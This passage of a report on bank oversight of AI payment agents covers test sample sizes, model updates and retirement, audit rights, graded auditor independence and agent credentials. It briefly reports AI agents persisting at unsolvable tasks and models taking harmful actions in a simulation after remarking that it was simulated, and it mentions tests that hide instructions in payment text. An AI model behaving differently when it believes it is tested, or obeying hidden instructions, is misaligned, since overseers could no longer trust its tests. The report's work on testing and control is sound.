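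Routine test cases aren't enough. Hsu and colleagues recommend adding conflicting instructions, failed tools, outdated data and outside documents that contain hidden instructions. The tests should also include payments that nobody can repair. In OpenAI's incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from a set that none of its models had solved, and the agents rarely gave up. If the only record of a supplier's account is wrong, the payment agent should stop and pass the case to a person. It fails the test if it finds a plausible number instead, even if that number is correct.

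Running the agent alongside staff shows how it handles current cases, including kinds the bank forgot to put in the replay. The agent proposes a repair, an employee makes one independently, and the bank compares the two. The employee shouldn't see the agent's answer first, because people tend to agree with a suggestion that looks reasonable.

The last stage tests the whole process, including the release of money. If the bank starts with 100 payments a day of no more than €200 each, it can misdirect at most €20,000 a day. But small payments may differ from large ones. If most of the €8,000 payments go to foreign suppliers and most of the €80 ones to the electricity company, three months of success with small payments doesn't justify raising the limit to €10,000.

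Before each stage, the bank should write down the minimum results the agent must achieve to pass. Hsu and colleagues call these minimums "floors", and an agent that misses a safety floor fails even if its average performance is high. Without floors set in advance, a project team that has spent six months on the agent will find reasons to excuse a bad result.

### How many clean cases are enough

If the agent makes a harmful error, such as paying the wrong account, in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a test would show no harmful error less than 5% of the time. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*.

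With 2,000 payments a day and 21 business days in a month, the illustrative bank gets these results:

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Harmful payments the test can't rule out | Business days of full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20 a day | Less than 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a day | 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | About 6 a month | 10 |
| 126,000 | 0.0024% | 1 a month | 63 |

A run of 3,000 cases without a harmful error is still compatible with two harmful errors a day. To support "at most one a month", the bank needs to show an error rate no higher than 1 in 42,000, which takes 126,000 clean cases. If one harmful error occurs during testing, the upper bound on the error rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases, and the bank would then need about 199,000 cases.

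Checking the answers also takes time. At two minutes per case, checking 126,000 cases would take 4,200 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. The bank can save much of that time on cases where it already knows the right answer, but not on live cases that staff haven't repaired themselves.

Running the same cases repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. A model can answer the same case differently each time, so repeated runs are worth doing, and Hsu and colleagues recommend them. But 100 cases run 30 times each are still only 100 cases. The bank learns a lot about whether the agent is consistent, but little about how it will handle suppliers, currencies and mistakes it hasn't met.

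The formula also assumes that the test cases represent future ones, which replayed cases often don't. Last year's payments contain none of this year's new suppliers, and fraudsters will change their methods once they learn that an agent repairs payments. Errors can also cluster. If a country changes its account number format, an agent that handled 126,000 earlier cases without error could get every payment to that country wrong on the same morning.

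An agent may also behave differently in a test than in live use. Anthropic re-created one of its incidents as a simulation for newer models. The models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. A bank can reduce this problem by making its test copy look as much like the live system as possible, but it can't be sure the problem is gone.

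For these reasons, limits on the agent's authority have to provide the protection that testing can't. If the bank's own payment system refuses any release over €10,000, the limit works however the model behaves and whatever the provider has changed. In the illustration, an average day's payments come to about €6 million, while the agent could release €20 million. A daily cap of €7 million would not interfere with normal work and would cut the worst case by nearly two thirds, a reduction that no feasible number of test cases could achieve.

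### What an update can change

The provider can change the agent's model, instructions or tools remotely, so the bank's test results may no longer apply even if the bank has changed nothing itself.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, ran four studies of how such changes affect financial decisions. The first used 32 invented cases covering credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and investment portfolios. Han ran each case three times, with the same instructions, on each of four dated releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus model that spanned 185 days. The second release's most common decision matched the first's in every case. The third and fourth releases each matched the first in 29 of the 32 cases, though not the same 29. Every changed decision was more cautious, for example "hold" instead of "buy".

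A change that makes an agent more cautious may not be an improvement for a bank. If the payment agent began passing 10% of its cases to staff instead of 2%, the number passed on each day would rise from 40 to 200, and the bank would need enough staff to handle them.

In the second study, Han kept the model fixed and changed the software around it. With the model's randomness setting at zero, Han tested a single agent and a chain of ten agents. Each arrangement's most common answer stayed the same every time, but the two arrangements agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. A provider that keeps the same model but splits the work between several agents could therefore change the answers more than a new model would, and a bank that asks only for notice of model changes would not be told.

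The third study examined a conventional credit-scoring model, whose output contains no randomness. Han retrained the model with more data and compared the two versions on 1,937 loan applications. Overall accuracy was almost identical (0.7901 against 0.7899 on a standard measure), but 23 decisions changed, all for applicants close to a cut-off. A provider could therefore truthfully report that its new version performs as well as the old one, even though some account holders would get a different decision.

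Han's last study again tested language models, using 32 real credit applications. One setup gave identical answers every time, but it approved all 32 applications, including 12 that the earlier credit model had refused. It would have passed a test of consistency alone, as would a payment agent that released every payment.

The studies are small, and none of them involved payments. Three of 32 decisions changed, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 25%. Most of the work on chains of agents used small models on local computers, and these may be less stable than the models banks buy. The comparison of Claude releases used openly dated versions, so it doesn't show that any developer secretly replaces a model under the same name. But the studies show that decisions can change even when the average doesn't, and a bank can act on that without knowing the precise rate.

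Han concludes that a firm should reauthorise an agent after any material change to its model, its surrounding software or the evidence the firm keeps. Where a provider won't preserve what the firm needs to reconstruct a decision, Han recommends delegating less or running the model locally. The principle is sound, but repeating the full acceptance tests after every small edit would take too much of the bank's time.

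### How long old versions last

The simplest protection is to stay on one version of the model, but developers eventually shut each version down to make room for newer ones. The dates below come from OpenAI's shutdown schedules and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the length of service is measured from the date in the version's name.

| Model version | Shutdown date | Length of service | Notice given |
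|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons, and GPT-4.1 got three months, so a bank shouldn't rely on having six. OpenAI may sometimes sell dedicated capacity to clients that need a model for longer.

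The cloud company's timetable can differ from the developer's. Amazon Bedrock, which offers many companies' models, gives either six months' or 45 days' notice for models launched since 7 September 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, older models stay on the service for at least 12 months. The agent provider should be able to say which timetable applies to the payment agent.

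When a model version disappears, an error is safer than a silent replacement because somebody would notice it. Google says that requests for a retired model on its cloud typically fail. But Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party summary, reports that on 1 December 2026 Google announced automatic routing for some older Gemini models, and that existing connections may continue working. If this means that a replacement handles requests addressed to the old model, an agent's behaviour could change without an error message. A bank should ask the agent provider whether it has such routing switched on.

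A fixed version of a model can still vary in its answers. Han ran one dated Claude model 320 times with its randomness setting at zero, and one answer differed. Developers can also remove settings that a bank's tests rely on. Anthropic removed the randomness setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026.

### Four ways to handle changes

A bank can ask for a fixed version, require advance notice, retest when something changes, or review the agent at regular intervals. Each measure has a different weakness, so the bank will probably want all four for a critical agent.

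| Method | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The model stays the same for a year or more | Instructions and tools can still change, and the developer chooses the end date |
| Advance notice | The bank can test before the change | The developer notifies the agent provider, which may not tell the bank |
| Retesting after a change | Effort goes where behaviour may have altered | It works only if the bank knows about the change |
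| Periodic review | It can catch changes that nobody announced | It may catch them months late |

The right to notice has to come from the contract with the agent provider. It's worth having, but the notice period can be short. A 60-day notice period contains about 43 business days, while the bank in the illustration needs 63 days of full volume to support "at most one a month". With only a quarterly review as protection, an agent that changed the day after one review could handle about 126,000 payments before the next.

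To retest the agent after a change, the bank can keep 3,000 past cases with the old version's answers, run the new version on them overnight and have staff read only the cases where the answers differ. If the answers differed as often as in Han's credit-scoring study, staff would have about 36 cases to read, roughly a day's work for one person. This comparison finds large changes quickly but can't establish whether rare errors have become more common, so the bank could lower the release limit until the new version has handled more live cases.

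Frequent updates make that evidence hard to accumulate. If the provider changes the agent every month and the bank counts only cases handled by the current version, the bank never has more than 42,000 cases to count. Even if it finds no errors in them, it can claim only that the agent makes at most three errors a month. Some of the earlier evidence still counts if few answers changed, though nobody can say exactly how much. A bank could reasonably ask the provider to bundle its routine changes into a few releases a year.

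Running the new version alongside staff also gets harder over time. When the bank first bought the agent, it had enough people to repair all 2,000 payments. The ten it has kept can repair only 450 a day, so 126,000 comparisons would take 280 business days.

To find unannounced changes, the bank can run the same 300 invented cases through the agent in the test copy every night and compare the answers with those from the night before. If an update changed 1% of decisions at random, at least one of the 300 answers would differ about 95% of the time. An occasional difference may only be the model's ordinary randomness, but several on the same night are reason to call the provider.

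The bank still has to decide which changes require which tests. Hsu and colleagues propose recording this in an agent reliability profile, which describes one agent as one firm has set it up. It covers how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls limit it. For the payment agent, the permitted actions would include changing an account number and releasing up to €10,000, and the prohibited ones might include changing its own access rights. The profile also has an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it or require partial retesting. A new model that could alter tested behaviour would normally cancel the profile, and so would permission for more consequential actions.

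Profiles come in three levels of assurance. At level 1 the bank compiles its documents and settings without running the agent, at level 2 the bank tests the agent, and at level 3 a qualified independent assessor tests it. A profile's overall level is that of its weakest part, so independent tests of the payment agent's controls can't make up for an untested claim about how much the agent does on its own. A supervisor should check the level first, since a neat level 1 document may describe an agent that nobody has tested.

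The profile is still a proposal, and it leaves the number of test runs to each test plan. Two banks could hold level 2 profiles for similar payment agents, one based on 300 cases and the other on 126,000. A supervisor should therefore also ask how many different cases the bank used, how many harmful errors it found, and which version of the agent it tested.

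## Writing audit and information rights into the contract

Much of the checking a bank has to do depends on information only the agent provider holds, such as which model version handled a payment and when the agent's instructions were last reworded. The provider has less reason to agree to share this information once the bank has signed the contract and moved its work across. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which adds detail to DORA, therefore requires a bank buying a service for a critical function to assess before signing whether the provider accepts terms that make audits possible in practice, including at the provider's premises.

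### The terms the rules call for

Article 30 of DORA sets out the European Union's contract terms, some compulsory in every technology contract and others only where the service supports a critical or important function. The Basel Committee's list is longer but less strict. It names 18 subjects that contracts "should consider", though the Committee expects contracts for critical services to include all 18 and six more.

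The tables below combine the main terms from both lists. The clauses on the right are invented examples for the payment agent.

**Every arrangement**

| Subject | Source | Clause for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| The service, and any subcontracting | DORA | The agent may correct and release failed payments of up to €10,000; the provider may use only the named model developer and cloud company |
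| Places of work and data storage | Both | A list of countries for all three companies, with notice before a change |
| Protection of data | Both | No memory or logs shared with other clients; no training on account holders' details |
| Service levels | Both | The share of payments repaired correctly, with an agreed way of counting errors |
| Timely information | Basel | Run records within one business day of a request, each with the exact model version |
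| Access and audit, for the bank and its supervisor | Basel | An inspection once a year and after any serious incident |
| Cooperation with supervisors | DORA | Direct answers to the supervisor's questions |
| Help with incidents | DORA | An engineer who knows the agent, free or at a price fixed in advance |
| Ownership of data, models and other assets | Basel | The bank keeps its instructions and test cases |
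| Ending the contract | Both | Notice periods, and return of the bank's data in a usable format |

**Critical services**

| Subject | Source | Clause for the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precise performance targets | Both | No more than one payment in 42,000 to a wrong account |
| Notice of developments that could affect the service | Both | 30 days' notice of a new model, instruction or tool, with test results |
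| Tested continuity plans | Both | A yearly test, with the results sent to the bank |
| Unrestricted access, inspection and audit | DORA | The bank, its chosen auditor and its supervisor may examine systems and records, and copy key documents |
| Help with simulated attacks | DORA | Testers may try to mislead the agent with instructions hidden in payment text |
| Rights over important subcontractors | Both | The same audit rights at the model developer and the cloud company |
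| A transition period on leaving | DORA | Continued service while the bank moves the work |

The two lists differ most on contracts for non-critical functions. DORA gives the bank audit rights only when the function is critical, while the Basel Committee wants banks to consider them in every contract. The Basel approach is safer for agents, because otherwise a bank that later widens a non-critical agent's permissions would have to ask for audit rights from a provider it already relies on.

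### Clauses that need careful wording

Rules on subcontracting cover some changes to an agent but not others. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) requires the provider to tell the bank in good time about a material change to the subcontracting behind a critical function. The provider may make the change only if the bank approves it or does not object within the notice period. If the provider makes the change despite an objection, the bank can end the contract.

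These rights would apply if the agent provider moved to another model developer. They probably wouldn't apply to a new model version from the same developer, since the subcontractor stays the same, and they certainly don't cover a reworded instruction. But a new version or a reworded instruction could change how the agent repairs payments. The contract should therefore list the changes that require notice: the model version, the instructions, the tools, the agent's memory and any division of the work among several agents. It also needs an exception for urgent security repairs, perhaps with notice within 24 hours. Without one, the provider would have to choose between breaking the contract and leaving a known vulnerability unfixed for 30 days.

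A promise to share "test results" is too vague, because the provider can satisfy it with a one-page summary. The bank should ask which version was tested, how many different payment cases it was tested on, how many harmful errors it made and which cases failed.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third-Party Service Providers* (2025) recommends that contracts give the firm the right to know which subcontractors can reach its systems or confidential data, and to reject some of them. It also suggests a clause on whether anyone may use the firm's data to train AI models. The guidance adds no new duties, but a bank can show it to a provider that is reluctant to accept these terms.

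The supervisor should have a right of access to the provider that doesn't depend on a request from the bank. Otherwise, a bank could make itself harder to investigate by not requesting an inspection. DORA gives the supervisor this right directly, and requires that the bank be able to end a contract whose conditions prevent effective supervision.

Some providers reserve the right to change their terms by posting a new version online, so a bank that overlooks this clause could lose the audit rights it negotiated. For contracts covering critical functions, the European Commission's 2024 regulation requires material changes to be set out in a dated document signed by all parties.

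### What an audit of an agent has to examine

To learn why an agent paid the wrong supplier, an auditor needs to see the agent's instructions, tools and records, and how people change them. A data centre inspection can check the locks, cameras, backup power and access to the building, but all of these could be in order when the agent makes such a mistake.

In the illustration, the agent handles about 42,000 payments a month. The auditor could use a program to check that the provider holds a run record for every payment in the bank's own log. Starting from the provider's list instead wouldn't reveal missing records. The auditor could then read 300 randomly chosen records in full, which would very probably reveal any serious defect that affected 1% of the month's records.

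The auditor also has to check what was running when the agent handled each case, since it may differ from the design documents. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, cite a package of AI safety filters that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. An inventory of package names and version numbers would not have revealed the problem.

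A genuine record can still mislead if it is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe checks by Certisyn, a verification company, on 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the company's tool stopped reading exactly at its size limit, so the saved copy might have held only the start of the page. A run record that cuts off long replies could likewise omit the passage where the agent chose an account number. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to show whether the observation finished, its source and what it left out.

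To examine changes, the auditor can pick five from the last quarter and follow each one from the first request through approval and testing to the notice the bank received. A demonstration is better than a policy document for checking access, so the auditor can ask an ordinary engineer at the provider to try to open another client's test records or delete a run record.

Auditing an AI agent service requires different skills from inspecting a building. DORA requires banks to check that auditors of technically complex services have suitable skills and knowledge, whether those auditors are the bank's own staff, an outside firm or a group working for several banks.

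### What each form of audit can establish

An assurance report is an independent assessor's report or certificate about a provider's controls. The best-known kinds are SOC 2 reports, which accountants write, and certificates of compliance with international standards such as ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for AI management.

| Form | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
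| The bank's own inspection | How the agent works with this bank's instructions and payments | Anything outside the records and days examined |
| Pooled audit by several banks | How the shared software, staff access and change process work | Each bank's own settings |
| SOC 2 report | Whether controls met chosen criteria, on one date (type 1) or over a period (type 2) | Whether the agent repairs payments correctly |
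| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the provider manages information security to the standard | The quality of the agent's decisions |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Whether the provider has an organised way of managing AI risks | Whether this agent, in this version, is reliable |
| Independent evaluation of a model | How one version behaved on chosen tests | The provider's software, the bank's payments and later versions |

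The Basel Committee accepts that certificates give banks a comparable baseline. But when a service is critical, certificates may not fully assure a bank that the provider's risk management works, so they don't remove the need for audits. The committee expects several forms of assurance for such services. It also expects a bank to compare each certificate with the bank's own requirements, because the assessor worked to a general standard and has probably never seen the bank's €10,000 limit.

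The European Commission's 2024 regulation forbids banks from relying over time only on certificates or on reports the provider supplies. A bank may use them only if, among other conditions, they cover the systems and key controls the bank has identified, they are up to date, and the assessor tested whether those controls work in practice. A type 1 SOC 2 report would fail the last of these conditions because it covers only the design of controls on one date. The bank must also have the right to ask for certificates or reports with a wider scope and to carry out its own audits.

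Scope is the easiest thing to overlook. If the agent provider launched the payment agent in September, a clean type 2 report for January to June may be accurate and still contain nothing about the agent. The bank should also check whether the report covers the cloud company, since such reports can leave it out.

The same regulation permits pooled audits and joint security tests. Pooled audits save the most money where banks would otherwise ask identical questions. If twelve banks split a €120,000 audit equally, each pays €10,000. Each bank would still have to check its own instructions, limits and credential, since an auditor working for all twelve won't spend long on any one bank.

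### Grading how independent an audit is

In a protocol first published in September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects, whereas people usually describe an auditor only as independent or not. The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence |
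|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different version, but some shared tools, filters or hosting | The provider, which keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud company | Nobody unnoticed, once the record is signed and an outsider has witnessed it |
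| 3 | Someone else, with enforceable access | No AI components, and a separate route to the data | Nobody unnoticed, even while the record is being made |

The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agent's tools and access, maps who pays and instructs whom, and compares the technical components of agent and auditor. If either side won't disclose its components, the middle grade can't exceed 1. The auditor then grades each important record, tests the agent with attacks, and has a named person decide on the opinion. The final report includes all three grades.

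The middle column matters because auditors increasingly use AI themselves. Suppose the bank hires a firm that checks the payment agent with a second agent built on the same model. If the first agent mistakes one timber supplier for another, the second may well do the same. The usual measure of this effect is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), the number of independent reviewers equivalent to *n* reviewers whose errors have correlation *ρ*. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Kohli's finding that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about two independent votes.

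They calculated the possible effect for an agent that matches invoices, a job close to payment repair. In their model, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. The second agent catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed, and the team reports 60% of those, so the audit reveals 5.9% of the missed faults. That figure applies to hidden instructions and altered payee details. The audit reveals no log tampering, because the rewritten log is the only evidence.

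An outside firm using the agent's own model family did little better, at 8.9% for most faults. An internal team using different technology and tamper-evident records reached at least 51.6%. If these results hold in practice, a bank could gain more by changing the auditor's tools than by paying for a more prestigious auditor.

Nobody has measured any of these rates. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs, and they warn against quoting the results as detection rates for real systems. With other plausible inputs, the 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out false alarms and anything human auditors find on their own. The zero for rewritten logs is more reliable because it follows from the lack of evidence, not from the chosen rates.

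The protocol has had two outside trials. Taiko Toeda repeated the calculations and showed that existing data can't establish how many faults would be missed by every reviewer from one model family. Certisyn applied the grades to its own systems, a self-review that would itself earn a 0 for control. As a next test, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in working agents and counting how many each kind of auditor finds.

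There is also disagreement about whether independence comes in grades. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) treats an auditor under the same administrative control as not independent, rather than slightly independent, which is a better way to read a 1 in the first column. A supervisor should avoid setting a pass mark, because in the model some audits that fail the suggested minimum for high-risk systems find more faults than one that meets it. The separate grades are more useful because they show the bank what to fix.

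For the payment agent, the evidence is probably the easiest thing to improve. The contract could require the provider to send the bank a digital fingerprint of the day's run records every evening. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed a record. The fingerprint wouldn't stop the provider from writing a false record originally.

### Where the rights stop

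The bank signs a contract with the agent provider, but the model developer or the cloud company holds some of the information the bank wants.

| Company | What an audit there could show | What the bank can do without access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Instructions, tools, run records and approvals of changes | Limit what the agent may do, or not buy it |
| Model developer | Which model answered, how the developer tested it and who can read stored requests | Run its own tests and require the agent provider to pass on notices |
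| Cloud company | Physical security, separation between clients and administrators' access | Use assurance reports and pooled audits |

On paper, audit rights under EU rules extend to the end of this chain. The European Commission's 2025 regulation requires subcontractors that support a critical function to grant the bank and its supervisor the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the provider does. The Basel Committee also expects these rights to cover nth parties that are essential to a critical service.

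Participants in the Consumer Bankers Association's roundtable criticised the EU and Singaporean rules on subcontractors as too prescriptive. According to the roundtable's report, banks often can't obtain audit rights from dominant cloud and AI companies, even when they negotiate directly. A young agent provider that buys model access on standard terms is unlikely to obtain those rights either, and without them it can't give a bank the right to audit the model company.

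In practice, then, the bank's rights will often not extend beyond the agent provider. A supervisor can check by asking to see the clause in the provider's contract with the model developer that extends them to the developer. If the provider says the clause is confidential, it can show the wording with the prices blacked out. The bank may already have a contract with the cloud company the provider uses, but its audit rights under that contract would normally cover only its own account, not the provider's.

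Outside auditors working for the model developers could fill part of this gap. They might be able to check things that no single bank could, such as whether a developer's test environments are cut off from the internet.

How much banks would gain depends on whether they could read the findings and whether the audits covered commercial services. If the developers chose and paid the auditors, the audits would reach at most grade 2 for control under the protocol. The auditors also wouldn't examine the software and instructions that a separate agent provider adds. A bank signing a contract now could require its agent provider to pass on any audit findings the provider receives from the model developer.

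### Why providers resist, and what their terms offer

Providers have good reasons to resist unlimited audits. If 40 banks each sent auditors for five days a year, the provider would have visitors on 200 of about 250 working days, and its clients would eventually pay for the staff needed to host them. An auditor searching shared logs might see who holds accounts at a rival bank. Details of the agent's filters would help an attacker, and each extra person with access to them makes a leak more likely. The trade groups add that even a cooperative AI company may be unable to produce the full account of a system's development that banks ask for.

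According to a question published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, DORA's phrase "unrestricted rights of access" is very troublesome and conflicts with strict laws on communications services. DORA does let the bank and the provider agree on another form of assurance where an audit would affect other clients' rights. The provider might remove other clients' data, let the auditor read sensitive documents only on its premises, or set up a test client. These are reasonable limits on how an audit takes place, but they don't justify a clause that replaces the audit with a certificate, because DORA doesn't let other contracts or the provider's policies impede the right to audit.

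The large providers' published promises are clearest about notice, but the notice periods apply to withdrawing a model, not to every change that could affect an agent.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a standard contract is usable. The examples below are invented.

| Subject | Wording that gives the bank little | More useful wording |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | The provider will supply its current SOC 2 report | The bank may also inspect, normally with 30 days' notice and without delay after a serious incident |
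| Supervisor | The provider will cooperate where the law requires | The bank's supervisor may inspect directly, without the bank's permission |
| Subcontractors | A current list is on the provider's website | The provider will write 30 days before a change, and the bank may object |
| Notice | The provider will announce significant changes | The provider will give notice of any new model, instruction or tool |

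A bank should also ask whether the provider has separate terms for regulated financial firms. The salesperson may not know, and the standard online agreement may not mention them.

### When the provider refuses

Some providers refuse because they are inexperienced. Participants in the US roundtable found that many smaller technology companies didn't know what banks have to ask for. Sending such a provider the text of Article 30 may help more than another round of negotiation.

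A small bank has a harder problem when a large provider knows the rules and still refuses. The bank can join others in asking for one set of terms, which also spares the provider dozens of separate negotiations. The trade groups similarly propose a standard set of questions that all banks would send to suppliers before signing. Under DORA, both sides must also consider any standard clauses that public authorities have developed.

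A bank that fails to get the terms it wants can also give the agent less authority. A small bank has less bargaining power, but it can do without those terms more easily because it has fewer repairs to check. If it has 100 failed payments a day and the agent only proposes repairs, one employee spending two minutes on each could check them all in three hours and 20 minutes. The bank in the main illustration would need about nine people to check 2,000.

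The bank would also benefit from keeping more records of its own. It can log every call the agent makes and use a simple program to check whether each new account number appears in the account holder's earlier payments. If it doesn't, the program holds the payment until an employee reviews it. The program needs nothing from the provider and contains no AI that could repeat the agent's mistake.

Whether such measures are enough depends on where the bank is. The New York State Department of Financial Services accepts that firms sometimes have little choice of provider. It expects them to document the risk, add their own controls and check regularly for better alternatives. The US trade groups likewise want banks to be able to accept some remaining risk if senior managers know about it. An EU bank has less freedom, because DORA's terms are compulsory for a critical function. If the provider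 refuses them, the bank must either not buy the agent or reduce the agent's role until the function is genuinely no longer critical.

The trade groups also want US agencies to accept reports from banks about providers that withhold necessary information. The agencies could use these reports to decide which providers to examine under the Bank Service Company Act, which lets them examine some companies that serve banks. Supervisors elsewhere could start by asking each bank which terms its agent provider refused. One refusal may just mean that the bank negotiated badly, but if twelve banks report the same refusal, the supervisor has good reason to contact the provider.

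## Giving the agent access to the firm's systems

The contract may limit the payment agent to failed payments of up to €10,000, but the bank's systems will carry out whatever the agent's credential allows. If the credential also gives access to payroll records, a faulty agent or someone who steals the credential can read them. The bank therefore has to choose how the agent logs in and restrict what it can do afterwards.

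### Five ways to log in

The quickest way to give an agent access is to give it an employee's password or let it work in a session the employee has already opened. The firm can also give it a shared service account, which is a login that several programs use and that belongs to no particular person, or a long-lived key, which is a string of characters that works until somebody cancels it. Under OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, the agent gets a token that covers certain operations and expires. Another option is to issue a new credential for each task, valid for a few minutes.

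| Method | Who holds the secret | What the bank's logs show | How fast the bank can revoke it | What a thief of the provider's store gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's password or session | The employee and the provider | The employee's name | In minutes, if the bank also closes open sessions | Everything the employee can reach |
| Shared service account | The provider and the account's other users | The account, but not which program used it | In minutes, but the other programs stop too | Everything the account can reach |
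| Long-lived key | The provider | The key, which identifies the agent only if nothing else uses it | In minutes, once someone knows of the theft | Access until someone cancels the key |
| Delegated token (OAuth) | The provider | The agent, and the person too if the token names both | Renewal stops at once; a token already issued may work until it expires | The permitted operations, for as long as the thief can renew the token |
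| Credential for each task | The provider, for a few minutes | The agent and the case | It expires by itself, and the bank can refuse new ones | The cases open at that moment |

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that people often share their own logins with agents, which leaves gaps in accountability that matter most in areas such as financial transactions. It also criticises long-lived keys, because anyone who obtains one can use it and people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

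Shared accounts also make it harder to stop an agent quickly when something goes wrong. If the payment agent uses the same account as four overnight programs, the employee who cuts off its access also stops those programs. She may spend an hour finding out what they do before she acts.

A cancelled OAuth access token may keep working until it expires, perhaps an hour later, because the payment system can often check the token's signature without asking the service that issued it. The provider usually also holds a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens for weeks or months. A thief who copies both can keep renewing his access until somebody cancels the refresh token.

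A thief can steal much less when each credential covers a single task. If each credential lasts ten minutes and the 2,000 cases arrive evenly over eight hours, about 42 are valid at any moment. If each works for only one payment, and payments average €3,000, a thief who steals all the valid credentials has access to about €125,000. However, the provider's software needs a lasting secret to request the next credential, and a thief who steals that secret can request credentials too. The provider can keep the secret in hardware that uses it without revealing it.

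Another protection, called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a private key. The software signs each request with the key, so a copied token is useless without the key. NIST considers this effective against many token thefts. The protection doesn't help if an intruder controls the provider's running software, because that software will sign the intruder's requests.

### How a token can name both the agent and a person

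*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the internet standard for trading one token for another. The new token can name both the person and the agent (delegation) or only the person (impersonation). With impersonation, the payment system can't distinguish her from the agent.

In the illustration, the person is the head of payment operations, who approved the standing instruction for repairs. The bank could arrange the exchange like this:

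1. The bank sends the furniture maker's case to the agent provider with a first token. It names the head of payment operations as the person for whom the work is done, and a field called "may_act" names the payment agent as the party allowed to act for her.
2. The provider's software adds a second token, which proves that it is the payment agent.
3. It sends both tokens to the bank's token service and asks for permission to repair this payment.
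4. The token service checks that both tokens are genuine and current, that the agent matches the one in "may_act", and that the bank's rules allow the request.
5. The token service issues a third token, valid for ten minutes.
6. The provider's software presents the third token with each of its 15 or so calls. The payment system checks it every time and logs both names.

The third token might contain these fields:

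| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Head of payment operations | The person for whom the agent acts |
| act | Payment repair agent | The party making the call |
| aud | Payment system | The system that should accept the token |
| scope | Read, correct, release | The permitted operations |
| exp | 10:50 | The time the token expires |

A scope such as "release" is too broad by itself because it doesn't specify the payment or the amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the bank add those details, so the token can cover only the €4,200 payment to the timber supplier.

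The log names the head of payment operations because she authorised this type of work. She hasn't looked at that payment, so a supervisor who finds her name on 2,000 payments a day shouldn't count them as 2,000 human approvals. If an employee does approve a particular payment, the bank should record that separately.

The exchange becomes harder to follow when the payment agent passes part of a case to a second agent. Under the standard, a token can list earlier agents as well as the current one, but only as background information, and the standard doesn't define how to verify the whole chain. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards offer no consistent way to represent these relationships across organisations, and proposes one. The proposal is an individual's draft that was due to expire on 1 November 2026. Until a common method exists, the bank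 could forbid the provider from passing the token on and require each agent to obtain its own.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

A token that names the right parties can still be stolen from the provider. The software company Salesloft sold an AI chat agent called Drift for companies' websites. Clients connected it to their systems, most often to Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those systems.

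Most of the dates below come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), and from CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. The date Salesforce reconnected comes from SecurityWeek.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder uses Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, to download material and add a guest user |
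| Afterwards | The intruder enters Drift's cloud environment and takes the tokens for clients' systems |
| 8 August | The first known theft from a client's Salesforce records |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 18 August | The last theft that Google had confirmed when it published its warning |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removes Drift from its app marketplace |
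| 26 August | Google's researchers publish their warning |
| 28 August | Google advises clients to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects to Salesloft's main platform, but Drift stays offline |

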